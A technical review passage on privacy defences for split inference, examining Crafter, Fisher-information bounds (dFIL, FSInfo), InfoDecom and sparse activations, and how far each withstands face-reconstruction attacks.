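The other measure, t-closeness, applies to published tables, such as hospital records without names. A reader who knows Bob's age and postcode may narrow his record to a small group. If everyone in that group has a stomach disease, the reader learns that Bob has one too. A table satisfies t-closeness if the distribution of diseases in every such group is within an earth mover's distance t of the distribution in the whole table. In their 2007 paper, Li and colleagues treat the overall distribution as public and limit only what a reader learns beyond it. Wang and colleagues treat the general appearance of faces in the same way.

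| | Differential privacy | t-closeness | PII |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Results with and without one person's data | A sensitive attribute in one group and in the whole table | Faces reconstructed from users' features and average faces |
| Measure of difference | Largest ratio between probabilities | Earth mover's distance | Earth mover's distance |
| What it applies to | Any dataset | The table being published | The given photos, with the given generator |

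The most important difference is in the last row. PII measures how one simulated attacker does on one set of photos, and it gives no worst-case guarantee. A different attacker could recover more, and another person's photo could be less well protected. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ε depends on the photos and the generator, but argue that a lower ε means a stronger defence with any generator that works well. In their tests of Crafter, identification accuracy, SSIM and feature similarity all rose with ε. This supports using ε to choose between settings of one system, but ε values from different generators can't be compared.

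PII is also an average over the batch. If 63 of 64 reconstructed faces match the average faces and the last is an exact likeness of Alice, only a sixty-fourth of her face's distance from the average faces counts towards ε. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) describes an extreme case of this problem, in which a procedure releases a person's complete record if the rest of the dataset has one particular, very unlikely content. Averaged over all datasets, an attacker's chance of recovering the record exactly is tiny, but when the dataset does have that content, the attacker gets all of it.

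A low ε does not even guarantee that the average face in the batch is hidden, because the distance ignores which reconstruction belongs to which photo. Suppose half of public faces have z = −1 and half have z = 1, and a batch contains one photo of each kind. If an attacker reconstructs both perfectly, the reconstructions match the public distribution exactly, so ε is zero even though both people are exposed. Crafter is less vulnerable to this than the definition suggests, because the phone compares each batch with a limited number of random strangers. Real faces vary in so many ways that none of these strangers is likely to look like Alice, so the phone has to change her reconstruction to reduce the distance.

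Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far Crafter is from the best possible result. Let ε* be the smallest ε that any altered features could achieve at the same utility loss. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

ε − ε* ≤ 4R₁ + 4R₂ + 2(Q₁ + Q₂)·√(log(1/δ)/(2b))

where b is the batch size. R₁ measures how easily the permitted discriminators can fit random noise, and R₂ measures the same for discriminators combined with the inversion of features. Q₁ and Q₂ are limits on the size of the scores and multiply together the sizes of the discriminator's layers, so they can be very large. For a batch of 64 and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.15, which means the last term alone is about 0.3 times the sum of Q₁ and Q₂.

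The bound therefore shows that larger batches bring Crafter closer to the best ε, but it may be too loose for estimating how close Crafter gets in practice. It also assumes that the phone has found the exact minimum of its objective, which gradient steps don't ensure, and that the simulated attacker is the right one. Even a system that is close to optimal can expose the faces if ε* is large.

A more recent paper, *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (2026), also compares what an attacker knows before and after seeing the features, but does so by calculating a lower bound on the attacker's reconstruction error in each case. It scores an encoder by how far the features shift that bound. A score of zero means that the features don't change the bound obtained from general knowledge of images alone.

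## How Crafter held up under attack

Wang and colleagues tested Crafter on CelebA, LFW and VGGFace2, three collections of photos of public figures. They split three standard image classifiers, ResNet-18, VGG16 and ResNet-50, after the first few layers. The server had to predict forty attributes on CelebA, ten on LFW, and one of five hair colours on VGGFace2. The face generator and the attackers' networks learned from public photos of people who did not appear in the private photos under attack.

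### Results in the two scenarios

In the deployment scenario on CelebA, Crafter at β = 1 lowered identification accuracy under the latent search from 49.22% to 8.59% and lowered the server's mean AUC by 0.05. Adversarial learning left about 30% of the faces identifiable and lowered mean AUC by 0.20.

In the development scenario, the same setting lowered identification accuracy from 43% to 10% and mean AUC by only 0.02. The drop in AUC may be smaller than in deployment because the new classifier learns from crafted features, whereas in deployment the company has trained the downstream model on ordinary ones.

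A rate of 8.59% is still far above chance. CelebA has about twenty photos per person, so the 21,000 private photos probably show around a thousand people, and a random guess would be right about 0.1% of the time.

The development scenario makes sense only if the volunteers' photos add something to public ones. In the test with a lopsided public collection, adding the volunteers' photos raised the mean AUC from 0.76 to 0.82. If crafting also lowers the AUC by 0.02 there, two thirds of that gain remains, but the researchers did not train a model on public photos and crafted features together, as a company would.

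The lopsided collection probably also makes volunteers' contribution look larger than it is. Every face in it shared one attribute, which a classifier therefore could not learn, but scoring at chance on one attribute lowers an average over forty by less than 0.01. Most of the 0.06 gap must have another cause, perhaps the number of photos the researchers discarded to make the collection lopsided. A company with a large, balanced public collection would gain less from volunteers.

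The identification rates were probably measured on far fewer photos than the roughly 4,000 CelebA and 1,000 LFW private test photos the paper lists. Every identification rate printed as a percentage with two decimals is, to rounding, a multiple of 1/384, as it would be if the test used six batches of 64 photos. If so, 8.59% is 33 faces out of 384, and the true rate could be between about 6% and 12%. The fall from 49.22% is much too large to be chance, but gaps of two or three points between attacks could easily be.

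### The human study

Wang and colleagues also recruited 35 university students through social media and showed each of them ten faces reconstructed from LFW features that Crafter had altered at β = 4.5. For each face, the students picked a photo of the same person from four candidates or answered that none matched, which was correct for two of the ten questions. The researchers scored the answers by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each possible answer and averages the results. The students scored 0.251, compared with 0.200 for guessing.

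The researchers conclude that Crafter also works against human observers, but their table of answers is slightly less reassuring. The students answered correctly 91 times out of 350, or 26%. Their accuracy was about 35% when the correct photo was the third or fourth candidate, but only about 11% when it was the first or second. Each position covers just two questions, so the gap may come from a few faces that stayed more recognizable after crafting.

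The study had no comparison group that saw reconstructions from unprotected features, so nobody knows how often the same students would have matched those. All the students were Asian and under 30, while LFW consists mostly of white public figures, and people tend to match faces from their own ethnic group better. A friend or colleague of the person pictured would also have an advantage over a stranger comparing photos.

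### Three adaptive attacks

The simplest adaptive attack is continued training, which undid much of DISCO's protection. The attacker keeps training either the decoder or the generator used in the latent search to reconstruct the original photos from crafted features. After 70 more rounds of decoder training, identification accuracy and SSIM stayed level or fell in both scenarios.

An attacker could also use a different face generator from the one on the phone, since Crafter might protect only against attacks that use its own. Wang and colleagues varied the length of the generator's latent vector between 200 and 500 numbers and tried a second network design. Identification accuracy on CelebA at β = 1 changed by no more than 3 percentage points.

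Another attack used StyleGAN and identified no faces on CelebA. On VGGFace2, its reconstructions had a mean SSIM of 0.20 to 0.27, compared with 0.27 to 0.32 for the small generator. This is strange because StyleGAN had given other researchers much better reconstructions than small generators on unprotected features. Either Crafter protects better against strong generators than weak ones, or this StyleGAN attack worked badly. Testing the same attack on unprotected features would settle the question, but the paper gives no such result.

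The VGGFace2 test also used settings at which the server performed poorly. The paper lists its usefulness as 0.50, 0.59 and 0.69. If these are mean AUC values, like the paper's other usefulness scores, the server did no better than chance at the strongest privacy setting. If they are instead the share of hair colours identified correctly, chance would be 0.20 and the server's performance was mediocre.

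Averaging was the attack that worked. The phone draws new random strangers each time it runs Crafter, so it alters the same photo differently on each run. If an attacker averages several versions, the changes that differ between them partly cancel, and what they share remains. With five versions of the same batch of 64 photos, identification accuracy at β = 1 rose from 8.59% to 20.31%.

The researchers' remedy is to shuffle the photos within the batch before each run, so that an attacker who averages the first item of every batch mixes the features of five different people. If the batch holds only a few photos, the phone stores its first result and sends the same features again. This table gives the identification accuracy on CelebA for these attacks and for the two leaks that the next part describes:

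| Attack | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent search | 5.98% | 8.59% | 13.02% |
| Averaging five versions | 10.16% | 20.31% | 26.56% |
| Averaging, after the phone shuffles | 0% | 0% | 0.52% |
| Latent search, with some private photos leaked | 6.77% | 10.93% | 13.28% |
| Classifier trained on leaked features with names | 9.38% | 17.97% | 21.09% |

The zeros overstate the effect of shuffling. An attacker who notices that averaging fails will stop averaging and get 8.59% again. They could also sort the features by photo before averaging them. Crafter keeps each photo's features close to the originals, so two versions of Alice's photo should usually resemble each other more than either resembles Bob's. Wang and colleagues did not test an attacker who sorts first, or one who combines what they learn from different photos of Alice. Neither shuffling nor storing would prevent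 the second attack.

### Does retraining only mislead the attacker?

Wang and colleagues argue that training on crafted features only teaches an attacker to connect unrelated faces. The failed decoder training is consistent with this, but their argument assumes that the crafted features are unrelated to the person, when in fact they are related.

The server can still read forty attributes from the features with little loss, so they must describe the face fairly well. The averaging attack recovers more than twice as many identities as the latent search, which would be impossible if the features held no information about the person. The clearest evidence that they hold such information is a test the researchers present as a limitation.

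In that test, the attacker had unprotected features from other photos of the same people, labeled with their names. They trained a classifier only on these features, then used it to identify people from crafted features without reconstructing their faces. At β = 1, it named the right person 17.97% of the time, about twice the rate of the latent search.

The researchers conclude that users must keep secret which name goes with their original features, and they consider this easy because users have no reason to share it. But every customer has the encoder, so an attacker needs only labelled photos of a person to compute that person's original features and carry out the attack. The attacker in the test had up to four fifths of each person's private photos, and someone with two portraits from a company website would do worse.

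In a separate test of leaked photos, the researchers let the attacker retrain the face generator on a tenth of each person's private photos, which raised identification accuracy only from 8.59% to 10.93%. But an attacker who knows whose photos they are would do better to train a classifier on the photos' features.

One likely reason the retrained decoder did not improve is that the attacker trained it to reduce squared pixel error, which depends mostly on light, pose, hair and background. A faint trace of identity hardly lowers that error, so this training does little to teach the decoder to use it. The decoder's failure to improve is therefore weak evidence that no trace remains.

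An attacker could train a network to predict a person's identity embedding directly from crafted features, using public photos run through Crafter and embeddings of the original photos from a freely available face recogniser. They would need no photo of Alice until they looked up the predicted embedding in a database. Wang and colleagues did not try this attack, although Xiao and colleagues had already found that predicting embeddings from unprotected features reveals far more than comparing reconstructed faces. *FaceLinkGen* (2026) uses such an attack against other face-protection systems. Against Crafter, it would probably do better than the latent search, because the classifier did well on crafted features without any training on them.

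### Changing the photo instead: Fawkes and LowKey

Fawkes and LowKey make faint changes to a photo before anyone encodes it. They address a different problem, in which a stranger collects Alice's named photos from the web and trains a face recogniser on them. Fawkes alters a photo so that a recogniser places it near another person's photos, and LowKey alters it so that a recogniser places it away from the original. If Alice posts the altered photos, the stranger's recogniser learns an inaccurate representation of her face.

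Wang and colleagues ran LFW photos through Fawkes and LowKey, encoded the results and attacked the features. Fawkes scored as badly as untouched photos because its changes are so faint that they disappeared when the attacker reconstructed the face. LowKey matched Crafter's identification accuracy with a higher AUC, but it misled only the recogniser, and a person looking at a reconstruction would recognise Alice. The researchers also cite work showing that better-trained recognisers can overcome such changes.

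Both tools are designed to mislead recognisers, but an attacker on split inference first tries to reconstruct a picture. The researchers therefore also tried changing photos to target the encoder. This hid identities well but lowered the AUC to 0.52, almost to chance. A tiny change to a photo can shift the features a long way. Crafter limits that shift through its utility loss, which neither tool does.

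### Running time

On an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, Crafter took 27.15 seconds for one LFW photo with 16,384 feature values, 30.82 seconds with 32,768 and 53.71 seconds with 65,536. LowKey took 87.45 seconds per photo, so Wang and colleagues call Crafter's running time comparable with that of existing methods.

More importantly, Crafter requires far more computation than split inference takes off the phone. In the 2017 *Neurosurgeon* tests, a mobile graphics processor ran all of AlexNet in 81 milliseconds. Crafter takes more than 300 times as long to process one photo on much faster hardware. It runs 500 rounds of crafting per photo, each with 150 Hessian products, for a total of 75,000 products, and each product requires calculations through the generator and the encoder. The server makes a single pass through the remaining layers.

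In the deployment scenario, a phone that could run Crafter in reasonable time could also run the whole network many times over and send only the answers, or nothing. Crafter makes sense there only if the downstream model is far larger than those tested, or if the company refuses to release it.

The method fits the development scenario better, because no downstream model exists yet and volunteers send their photos once. A volunteer with a hundred photos would need about 45 minutes at the fastest of the three rates. That is acceptable on a good home computer, but a phone would take much longer.

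The researchers have already shortened one of Crafter's two slow steps, the simulated attacker's search, by using a small network to guess its starting point. The other, the approximate inverse Hessian, now takes 71.5% of the running time, and they leave speeding it up to future work. Even if that step took no time, the fastest case would still need almost 8 seconds per photo.

### Attacks since 2024

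There seems to be no published re-test of Crafter against a diffusion-based or flow-based attack. Papers on newer attacks test them against other defences, most often DISCO. *DRAG* initially failed against the strongest setting of DISCO, but leaving out the channels with very small values reduced the perceptual distance between the reconstructions and the originals from 0.745 to 0.378. When Ren and colleagues trained FIA-Flow on features protected by DISCO, a classifier still recognised 59.0% of the reconstructed objects, compared with 71.3% without the defence.

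Perera and colleagues also trained their attack on the defended features. When DISCO removed 40% of the channels, the perceptual distance rose only from 0.171 to 0.227, while the defence lowered the attacked network's accuracy by 2.0 percentage points.

These results don't carry over directly to Crafter, because DISCO deletes channels, while Crafter keeps every value and shifts it in a direction chosen to mislead a search through a face generator. An attack trained on pairs of photos and features doesn't use such a search, so it might be harder to mislead. But it might also learn little from the pairs, as the retrained decoder did.

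The experiment would take little compute. FIA-Flow needs at most 4,096 pairs, which Crafter could produce in about 31 hours on one RTX 3090 at its fastest rate, and 128 pairs would take less than an hour. Any future speed-up of Crafter would also let attackers produce these pairs faster. Researchers would have to score the reconstructions by identity rather than by how sharp or convincing they look.

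## Adding noise with a provable limit on reconstruction: Fisher information and InfoDecom

Researchers tested the earlier defences against particular attacks, and several later failed against new ones. Most of these defences add no randomness, so a given photo always produces the same features. If no two photos produce the same features, an attacker with enough computing time can in principle find the original photo, and only the difficulty of the search protects Alice.

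If the phone adds random noise to every feature value, many slightly different photos could have produced what the server received, and no amount of computing can determine which one did. Statisticians can calculate the smallest possible error in estimating a quantity from noisy measurements. Applied to features, this calculation limits how accurately any attack, including one not yet invented, can reconstruct the photo, as long as the calculation's assumptions are met.

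Differential privacy is a poor fit for split inference because it would make the features of any two photos almost indistinguishable, so the server could hardly tell a smile from a frown. In *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023) accept that the features reveal something about the photo and instead limit how closely anyone can reconstruct it. They assume the attacker knows everything about the encoder except the random numbers.

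### Fisher information and dFIL

Suppose the phone sends Enc(x) plus normally distributed noise with variance σ². The Jacobian, J, is a table of how fast each feature value changes when each pixel value changes. The Fisher information matrix of the features is

FIM(x) = JᵀJ / σ²

It has one row and one column per pixel value, and its entries are large when the features respond strongly to the pixels compared with the noise. Diagonal Fisher information leakage, or dFIL, reduces the matrix to one number:

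dFIL(x) = Tr(FIM(x)) / d

Here d is the number of pixel values and Tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. A classical result in statistics, the Cramér-Rao bound, then gives

average of ‖x̂ − x‖² / d ≥ 1/dFIL(x)

where x̂ is the attacker's reconstruction and the average runs over the random noise. Solving for σ shows how much noise the phone needs for a chosen dFIL:

σ = √(Tr(JᵀJ) / (d · dFIL))

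This works only if the encoder is smooth, so Maeng and colleagues replace abrupt operations with gradual ones. For example, they use average pooling instead of max pooling.

The limit applies to a single transmission. Fisher information from independent draws of noise adds up, so if Alice's phone sends the same photo ten times with fresh noise, dFIL rises tenfold and the guaranteed error falls to a tenth. The phone can avoid this by reusing its first result, as Crafter does with small batches. The formula also treats σ as fixed. If the phone sets σ from each photo's Jacobian, the noise level leaks a little information about the photo.

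### Attackers who know what photos look like

The Cramér-Rao bound covers only unbiased attackers, whose reconstructions average to the true photo over many draws of noise. Hardly any real attacker is unbiased. An attacker who ignores the features and always guesses the average face has a mean squared error equal to the variance of the photos, which can be far below 1/dFIL. Trained decoders and searches through a face generator are also biased toward typical faces.

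Maeng and colleagues therefore derived a second bound, from a result called the van Trees inequality, which holds for any attacker:

average error ≥ 1 / (average dFIL + Tr(P)/d)

The average is now over photos as well as noise. The matrix P measures how much the attacker knows before seeing any features. If every pixel value varied independently and normally with variance 1, Tr(P)/d would be 1. With 1/dFIL = 10, the error would then be at least 1/(0.1 + 1) = 0.91, compared with 1 for a guess made without the features. Pixels in real photos depend heavily on their neighbours, so P is larger and the guarantee is weaker.

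On artificial data with a known P, an unbiased attack matched the first bound, and a biased attack went below the first bound but not the second. P is unknown for real images, so Maeng and colleagues estimated it from samples. The method needs a smooth distribution, but real images occupy a thin part of the space of possible pixel values, so they first added noise to the images. With a noise standard deviation of 0.25, the estimated bound held on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With 0.01, an attack on CIFAR-10 did better than the bound should allow. They recommend treating the bound as a guideline when P is only an estimate.

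The added noise also makes the bound less meaningful, because the bound limits how accurately an attacker can reconstruct the noisy image. An attacker who knew the clean image exactly would still have a mean squared error of 0.25² = 0.0625 against the noisy one, so a guaranteed error of 0.0625 or less doesn't rule out a perfect copy of the original.

### An example with two pixels

In this constructed example, a photo has two pixels. The encoder multiplies the first by 2 and the second by 0.1, and the noise variance is 1. The Fisher information is 4 for the first pixel and 0.01 for the second, so dFIL is 4.01/2 = 2.005. The second row of the table assumes that each pixel is normally distributed with variance 1 and that the attacker knows this distribution.

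| Attacker | Error, pixel 1 | Error, pixel 2 | Average error | Bound from dFIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best unbiased attacker | 0.25 | 100 | 50.1 | 0.50 |
| Best attacker with prior knowledge | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

For the unbiased attacker, the bound is a hundred times too low. The trace adds up the information about both pixels before taking the inverse, so the exposed pixel dominates the result. A company that relied on dFIL to guarantee an average error of 50 would add noise with about a hundred times the necessary variance, which would reduce the server's accuracy. The extra noise would at least protect the first pixel, which the attacker could otherwise read fairly well despite the average error of 50.1. That pixel's error would rise from 0.25 to about 25.

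Prior knowledge removes most of the discrepancy. If a pixel varies by about 1, an attacker can guess its mean and get an error of about 1 instead of 100.

### The spectrum-aware bounds of August 2026

*Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, which Maeng co-wrote, replaces the inverse of the trace with the trace of the inverse:

average error ≥ Tr((average FIM + P)⁻¹) / d

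In the two-pixel example, this gives 0.60, exactly the best attacker's error. The old and new bounds agree when the encoder preserves equally well every direction in the image, meaning any pattern of pixel changes, such as an overall brightening. Otherwise, the new bound is higher.

The second improvement covers encoders that add no noise, for which the dFIL bound is always zero. If the encoder in the example added no noise and ignored the second pixel, the attacker could only guess that pixel, and the new bound would be 0.50. If the encoder instead multiplied the pixel by 0.1, the attacker could divide by 0.1 and recover it exactly, so the bound would be zero.

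Real networks rarely ignore a direction completely, so the researchers treat a direction as ignored if the encoder's response to it is below a ten-thousandth of the strongest response. With a cut-off of one hundredth, some attacks did better than the bound allows, and with no cut-off, the bound held but was very loose. For encoders without noise, the useful version of the bound therefore depends on both a proof and a threshold chosen by experiment.

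With the chosen threshold, no attack beat the bounds in tests on encoders ranging from simple matrices to ResNet-18 cut at three depths. The bounds were loosest for deeper, trained networks, either because they don't fully account for the difficulty of inverting a deep network or because the attacks were too weak. Weak attacks are a plausible explanation because the researchers, to save time, attacked the deep encoders only with a search and not with trained decoders.

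They also derived a bound on LPIPS, the perceptual distance, the first of its kind. It held in every test but hardly changed as the encoder sent fewer numbers, so it is little help in choosing between encoders.

### What a given dFIL costs in accuracy

*Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information* (Maeng, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2022) first applied dFIL to split inference, and the 2023 paper improved the method. Both papers split ResNet-18 at three depths and measured its accuracy on CIFAR-10, where random guessing scores 10%.

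Noise alone ruined the network at the earlier cuts, so they reduced the amount needed. A compression layer at the end of the encoder merges the features into fewer channels, and a matching layer on the server expands them again. An extra training term rewards features that are large compared with their response to pixel changes. In 2023, they also added noise during training, so that the server's layers learned to cope with it. The table shows accuracy at 1/dFIL = 10:

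| Cut | 2022: noise only | 2022: with compression | 2022: with compression and extra training term | 2023: noise only | 2023: all improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first convolution | 9.86% | 10.49% | 13.57% | 10.70% | 74.44% |
| After block 4 | 17.75% | 85.00% | 86.93% | 22.11% | 91.35% |
| After block 6 | 91.33% | 92.57% | 90.24% | 78.48% | 92.35% |

Without protection, the network's accuracy was 93.08% in 2022 and 92.70% in 2023. The improved system lost just over one percentage point at the middle cut and 18 points at the earliest cut, which suits a weak device best. At the stricter setting of 1/dFIL = 100, its accuracy at the earliest cut fell to 57.97%.

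Reconstructions became less similar to the originals as dFIL fell, in both the 2022 tests and the 2023 tests, which used a trained decoder. In the 2022 tests, a search that favours smooth images produced nothing recognisable from any cut at 1/dFIL = 10 or above. From the deepest cut, the search failed at every dFIL tested, so the noise there wasn't needed to stop it.

In a test close to the development scenario, Maeng and colleagues trained the encoder on CIFAR-100, froze it, and trained the server's part on noisy features of CIFAR-10 photos. Accuracy was 80.16% at 1/dFIL = 10 and 70.27% at the stricter setting of 100. When they trained the encoder on a held-out fifth of CIFAR-10 instead, accuracy at 100 was 78.65%. A company that wants this much privacy therefore benefits from training its encoder on public photos that resemble its users' photos.

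### Maximising what remains unknown

An encoder can also learn to leave more uncertainty about the photo. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, start from the conditional entropy H(X | Z), the uncertainty about the photo X that remains once someone has seen the features Z. It is the photo's total uncertainty minus the mutual information that TIPRDC tries to preserve. They prove that for any attacker,

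average error ≥ e^(2·H(X|Z)/d) / (2πe)

In the two-pixel example with prior knowledge, this bound is √(0.20 × 0.99) = 0.44, the geometric mean of the two errors. It lies between the dFIL bound of 0.33 and the exact value of 0.60.

Nobody can calculate H(X | Z) directly for images, so Xia and colleagues model the features as overlapping, normally distributed clusters, with three for each class the server has to recognise. Differences between clusters help the server, while the spread within a cluster mostly reflects details of individual photos. During training, a penalty makes this spread small compared with the noise, so the noise hides most of the detail but leaves the clusters distinguishable.

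They added the penalty to seven existing defences, including ResSFL, with VGG11 cut after two convolutional layers. For each defence, they trained a new decoder with full access to the encoder and the training photos. The table shows averages over the seven defences, with errors on test photos:

| Dataset | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Decoder's error without penalty | Decoder's error with penalty |
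|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.91% | 88.92% | 0.0179 | 0.0200 |
| FaceScrub | 81.26% | 81.38% | 0.0079 | 0.0111 |

The improvement does not reduce accuracy, though the seven defences had already lowered it by several points on FaceScrub, where the unprotected network scored 86.69%. The protection is still weak. An error of 0.0111 means a typical pixel is wrong by about a tenth of the range from black to white, and the average SSIM of the reconstructed faces fell only from 0.794 to 0.752.

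The theorem is sound, but it gives the user no number because it requires the photo's total uncertainty, H(X), which nobody knows. Xia and colleagues substitute a constant, which lets them rank encoders and train better ones but not promise Alice a minimum error. If real photos lie on a thin surface in the space of pixel values, as the spectrum-aware researchers assume when they smooth theirs, H(X) is minus infinity and the bound is zero.

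### InfoDecom

In *InfoDecom*, Deng, Lu and Duan (2025) address the case where dFIL did worst, a client encoder with a single convolutional layer. They attribute the loss of accuracy to redundant information. A shallow encoder passes on nearly everything in the photo, and existing defences add enough noise to hide all of it. If the phone first removes information the server doesn't need, less noise should achieve the same guarantee.

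InfoDecom removes information in two stages. The first borrows from JPEG compression. The phone converts the photo from red, green and blue to brightness and colour, divides it into blocks of 8 by 8 values, and represents each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, ranging from flat to finely textured. It then deletes the strongest patterns, which are the coarse ones people rely on when they look at a picture, and by default keeps 54 of the 64.

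The second stage takes place during training. A clustering loss,

L_cl = average of ‖z_i − z_j‖²

compares the features of each photo, z_i, with those of another photo picked at random, z_j, and pulls them together. The encoder minimises λ·L_cl plus the ordinary classification error, while the server's layers minimise only the classification error.

The encoder can lower the clustering loss without making the features more private. If it halves all the feature values, the loss falls to a quarter, but the server can double them again. The required noise also halves, because it scales with the Jacobian. The extra training term used with dFIL avoids this problem by dividing by the size of the features.

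### InfoDecom's noise and its guarantee

InfoDecom sets its noise with FSInfo, a measure that Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis*, derived from the same Fisher information matrix. Where dFIL uses the trace, FSInfo uses the determinant:

FSInfo = −½·log(2πe) + log(det(FIM)) / (2d), averaged over photos

Lower values mean less leakage. To reach a chosen value, the phone adds noise with standard deviation

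σ = det(JᵀJ)^(1/(2d)) / (e^FSInfo · √(2πe))

An unbiased attacker's average error is then at least e^(−2·FSInfo)/(2πe). In the two-pixel example, this bound is again a geometric mean, √(0.25 × 100) = 5, which is ten times the dFIL bound and a tenth of the true average error. In tests of two networks, each cut at four points, FSInfo tracked the error of a trained decoder more closely than dFIL or two other measures.

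Unlike the trace, the determinant would be zero if the encoder ignored the second pixel. The guaranteed average error would then be infinite, although the attacker could still read the first pixel with an error of 0.25. InfoDecom's first stage deletes some patterns completely, so under the exact formula the phone would add no noise. In practice, Deng and colleagues calculate the determinant from the diagonal entries alone, which are generally not zero, so the phone does add noise.

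The guarantee covers only unbiased attackers, and the tests used a trained decoder as the attacker. The table compares the guaranteed error, calculated from the formula, with the decoder's actual error. Pixel values run from −1 to 1.

| FSInfo | Guaranteed error (unbiased attackers) | Decoder's error, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Decoder's error, CelebA | Accuracy, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
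| −0.5 | 0.16 | 0.0837 | 73.56% | 0.174 | 92.98% |
| −1 | 0.43 | 0.0843 | 73.29% | 0.194 | 96.93% |
| −1.5 | 1.18 | 0.0874 | 71.62% | 0.220 | 88.23% |
| −2 | 3.20 | 0.0878 | 68.74% | 0.245 | 83.71% |

At the default of −1, the decoder's error on CIFAR-10 was a fifth of the guaranteed minimum. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only unbiased decoders, but a guarantee that an ordinary decoder can beat by this much gives Alice little protection. At −2, the guaranteed minimum is above 1, the largest error possible from guessing mid-grey for every pixel. Going from −0.5 to −2 raised the guaranteed minimum twentyfold but raised the decoder's error on CIFAR-10 by only 5%.

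Deng and colleagues also removed one component at a time on CIFAR-10:

| Version | Accuracy | Decoder's error |
|---|---|---|
| Full InfoDecom | 73.29% | 0.0843 |
| Without deleting wave patterns | 62.73% | 0.0849 |
| Without the clustering loss | 74.53% | 0.0835 |
| Without noise | 72.74% | 0.0826 |

Deleting wave patterns raised accuracy by more than ten points at the same FSInfo, which supports their explanation of the accuracy loss. The guarantee depends entirely on the noise, yet the noise made almost no difference to the decoder. This is probably because a sufficiently powerful decoder can adapt to small amounts of noise, much as image-denoising networks do (Liu, 2025, *Information Sifting Funnel*).

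Deleting more patterns did hinder the decoder. With 41 of the 64 left, its error on CIFAR-10 rose to 0.150 and the server's accuracy fell to 69.05%. With 18 left, the error was 0.249 and the server's accuracy was at chance level. An attacker without useful features would therefore get an error of roughly 0.25, and the decoder's error at the default setting was about a third of that. On CelebA, where the server judged whether a face is attractive, the error reached 1.10 with 18 patterns left. A plain mid-grey image would have had a lower error, so the decoder itself had failed in that test.

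Deng and colleagues report a better trade-off than four other defences, including noise set by dFIL. They describe the dFIL defence as noise alone and don't mention its compression layer or extra training term. With both, the 2023 dFIL system reached 74.44% accuracy on CIFAR-10, using the same network cut at the same point. The two papers measure reconstruction differently, so we can't tell from their results which system hides more at this accuracy.

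InfoDecom takes less computation than Crafter. On a data-centre graphics processor, it took 6.64 milliseconds per CelebA photo, mostly to calculate the Jacobian, compared with 0.26 milliseconds for the client encoder alone. A phone would be slower.

### Pixel error and identity

All these guarantees concern average pixel error, but Alice cares about whether someone can recognise her. Maeng and colleagues acknowledge that pixel error doesn't always reflect how meaningful a likeness is, that the error on a single photo can be lower than the average, and that their bound doesn't cover attackers who infer a property without reconstructing the photo. Crafter's privacy measure does compare faces, but it covers only one simulated attacker.

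Suppose an attacker perfectly reconstructs Alice's eyes, nose and mouth, which fill 5% of the picture, and the rest has a mean squared error of 0.1. The error over the whole picture is 0.095, nearly as high as if the whole face were lost. Making every pixel brighter by 0.2 gives an error of 0.04 and leaves her fully recognisable.

Identifying one person out of a million also takes only about 20 bits of information. The bound of Xia and colleagues depends on the remaining uncertainty divided by the number of pixel values, which is 49,152 for a photo of 128 by 128 pixels. Revealing 20 more bits lowers the guaranteed error by about 0.06%, so an encoder could reveal Alice's name with almost no effect on the guarantee.

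Handwritten digits show the same problem on a small scale. *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* averages all the MNIST images of each digit. Someone who knows only that an image shows a 7, at most 3.3 bits of information, can guess the average 7 and come surprisingly close to the original. Some digits stayed readable even when the features lowered the error bound by only 0.5% from its value without features. The server needs to learn which digit an image shows in order to classify it, so no encoder can hide those 3.3 bits from the server.

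The tests on faces support the same conclusion. On FaceScrub, the server's task was to name the person, and it was still right about 80% of the time with the defences that raised the decoder's error most. InfoDecom deletes coarse patterns partly because earlier work had found that face recognition still works without many of them. Deleting them makes a reconstruction look wrong to a person and increases its pixel error, but it may leave most of the information a face recogniser needs. Deng and colleagues did not test this with a face recogniser.

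The spectrum-aware approach could in principle address identity directly. Its perceptual bound works for any sufficiently smooth function of the image, and an identity embedding could replace LPIPS. The underlying inequality would also cover an attacker who predicts the embedding without reconstructing a face. Nobody seems to have calculated such a bound. It might be as flat as the LPIPS bound, and it would still apply only to a single photo.

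## Sending only part of the features: sparse activations, shuffled tokens and several servers

Most of the defences described so far send one server a full set of features and try to make those features less revealing. A phone could instead send only some of them, or divide them among several servers so that no operator receives everything. Engineers already send less data to save bandwidth, and some have suggested that this also improves privacy, although a small part of the features can still reveal a lot. Singh and colleagues found that a single channel often preserves the layout of a whole image.

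### Sparse activations: values and positions

A common way to send less is top-k sparsification. The phone keeps the k largest feature values and sets the rest to zero. It then sends the kept values with their positions in the stack of grids, which the server needs to put the values back. Compression engineers usually treat the positions as side information for decoding.

But the positions depend on the photo. If a filter for slanted edges gives one of its strongest responses near the top left, the photo probably has a slanted edge there. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026) measured how much the values and the positions each reveal on their own.

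They split ResNet-18 after four of its eight blocks. A face photo of 48 by 48 pixels then produces 4,608 feature values, of which the phone keeps 5%, or 230. The cost in bits per feature value is at most

H₂(ρ) + ρ·b

where ρ is the share of values kept, b is the number of bits per kept value, and H₂(ρ) = −ρ·log₂ρ − (1 − ρ)·log₂(1 − ρ) is the cost of listing the positions. With ρ = 0.05 and b = 16, the positions cost 0.29 bits and the values 0.80, compared with 16 bits for the full features. The positions for one face fit into about 165 bytes.

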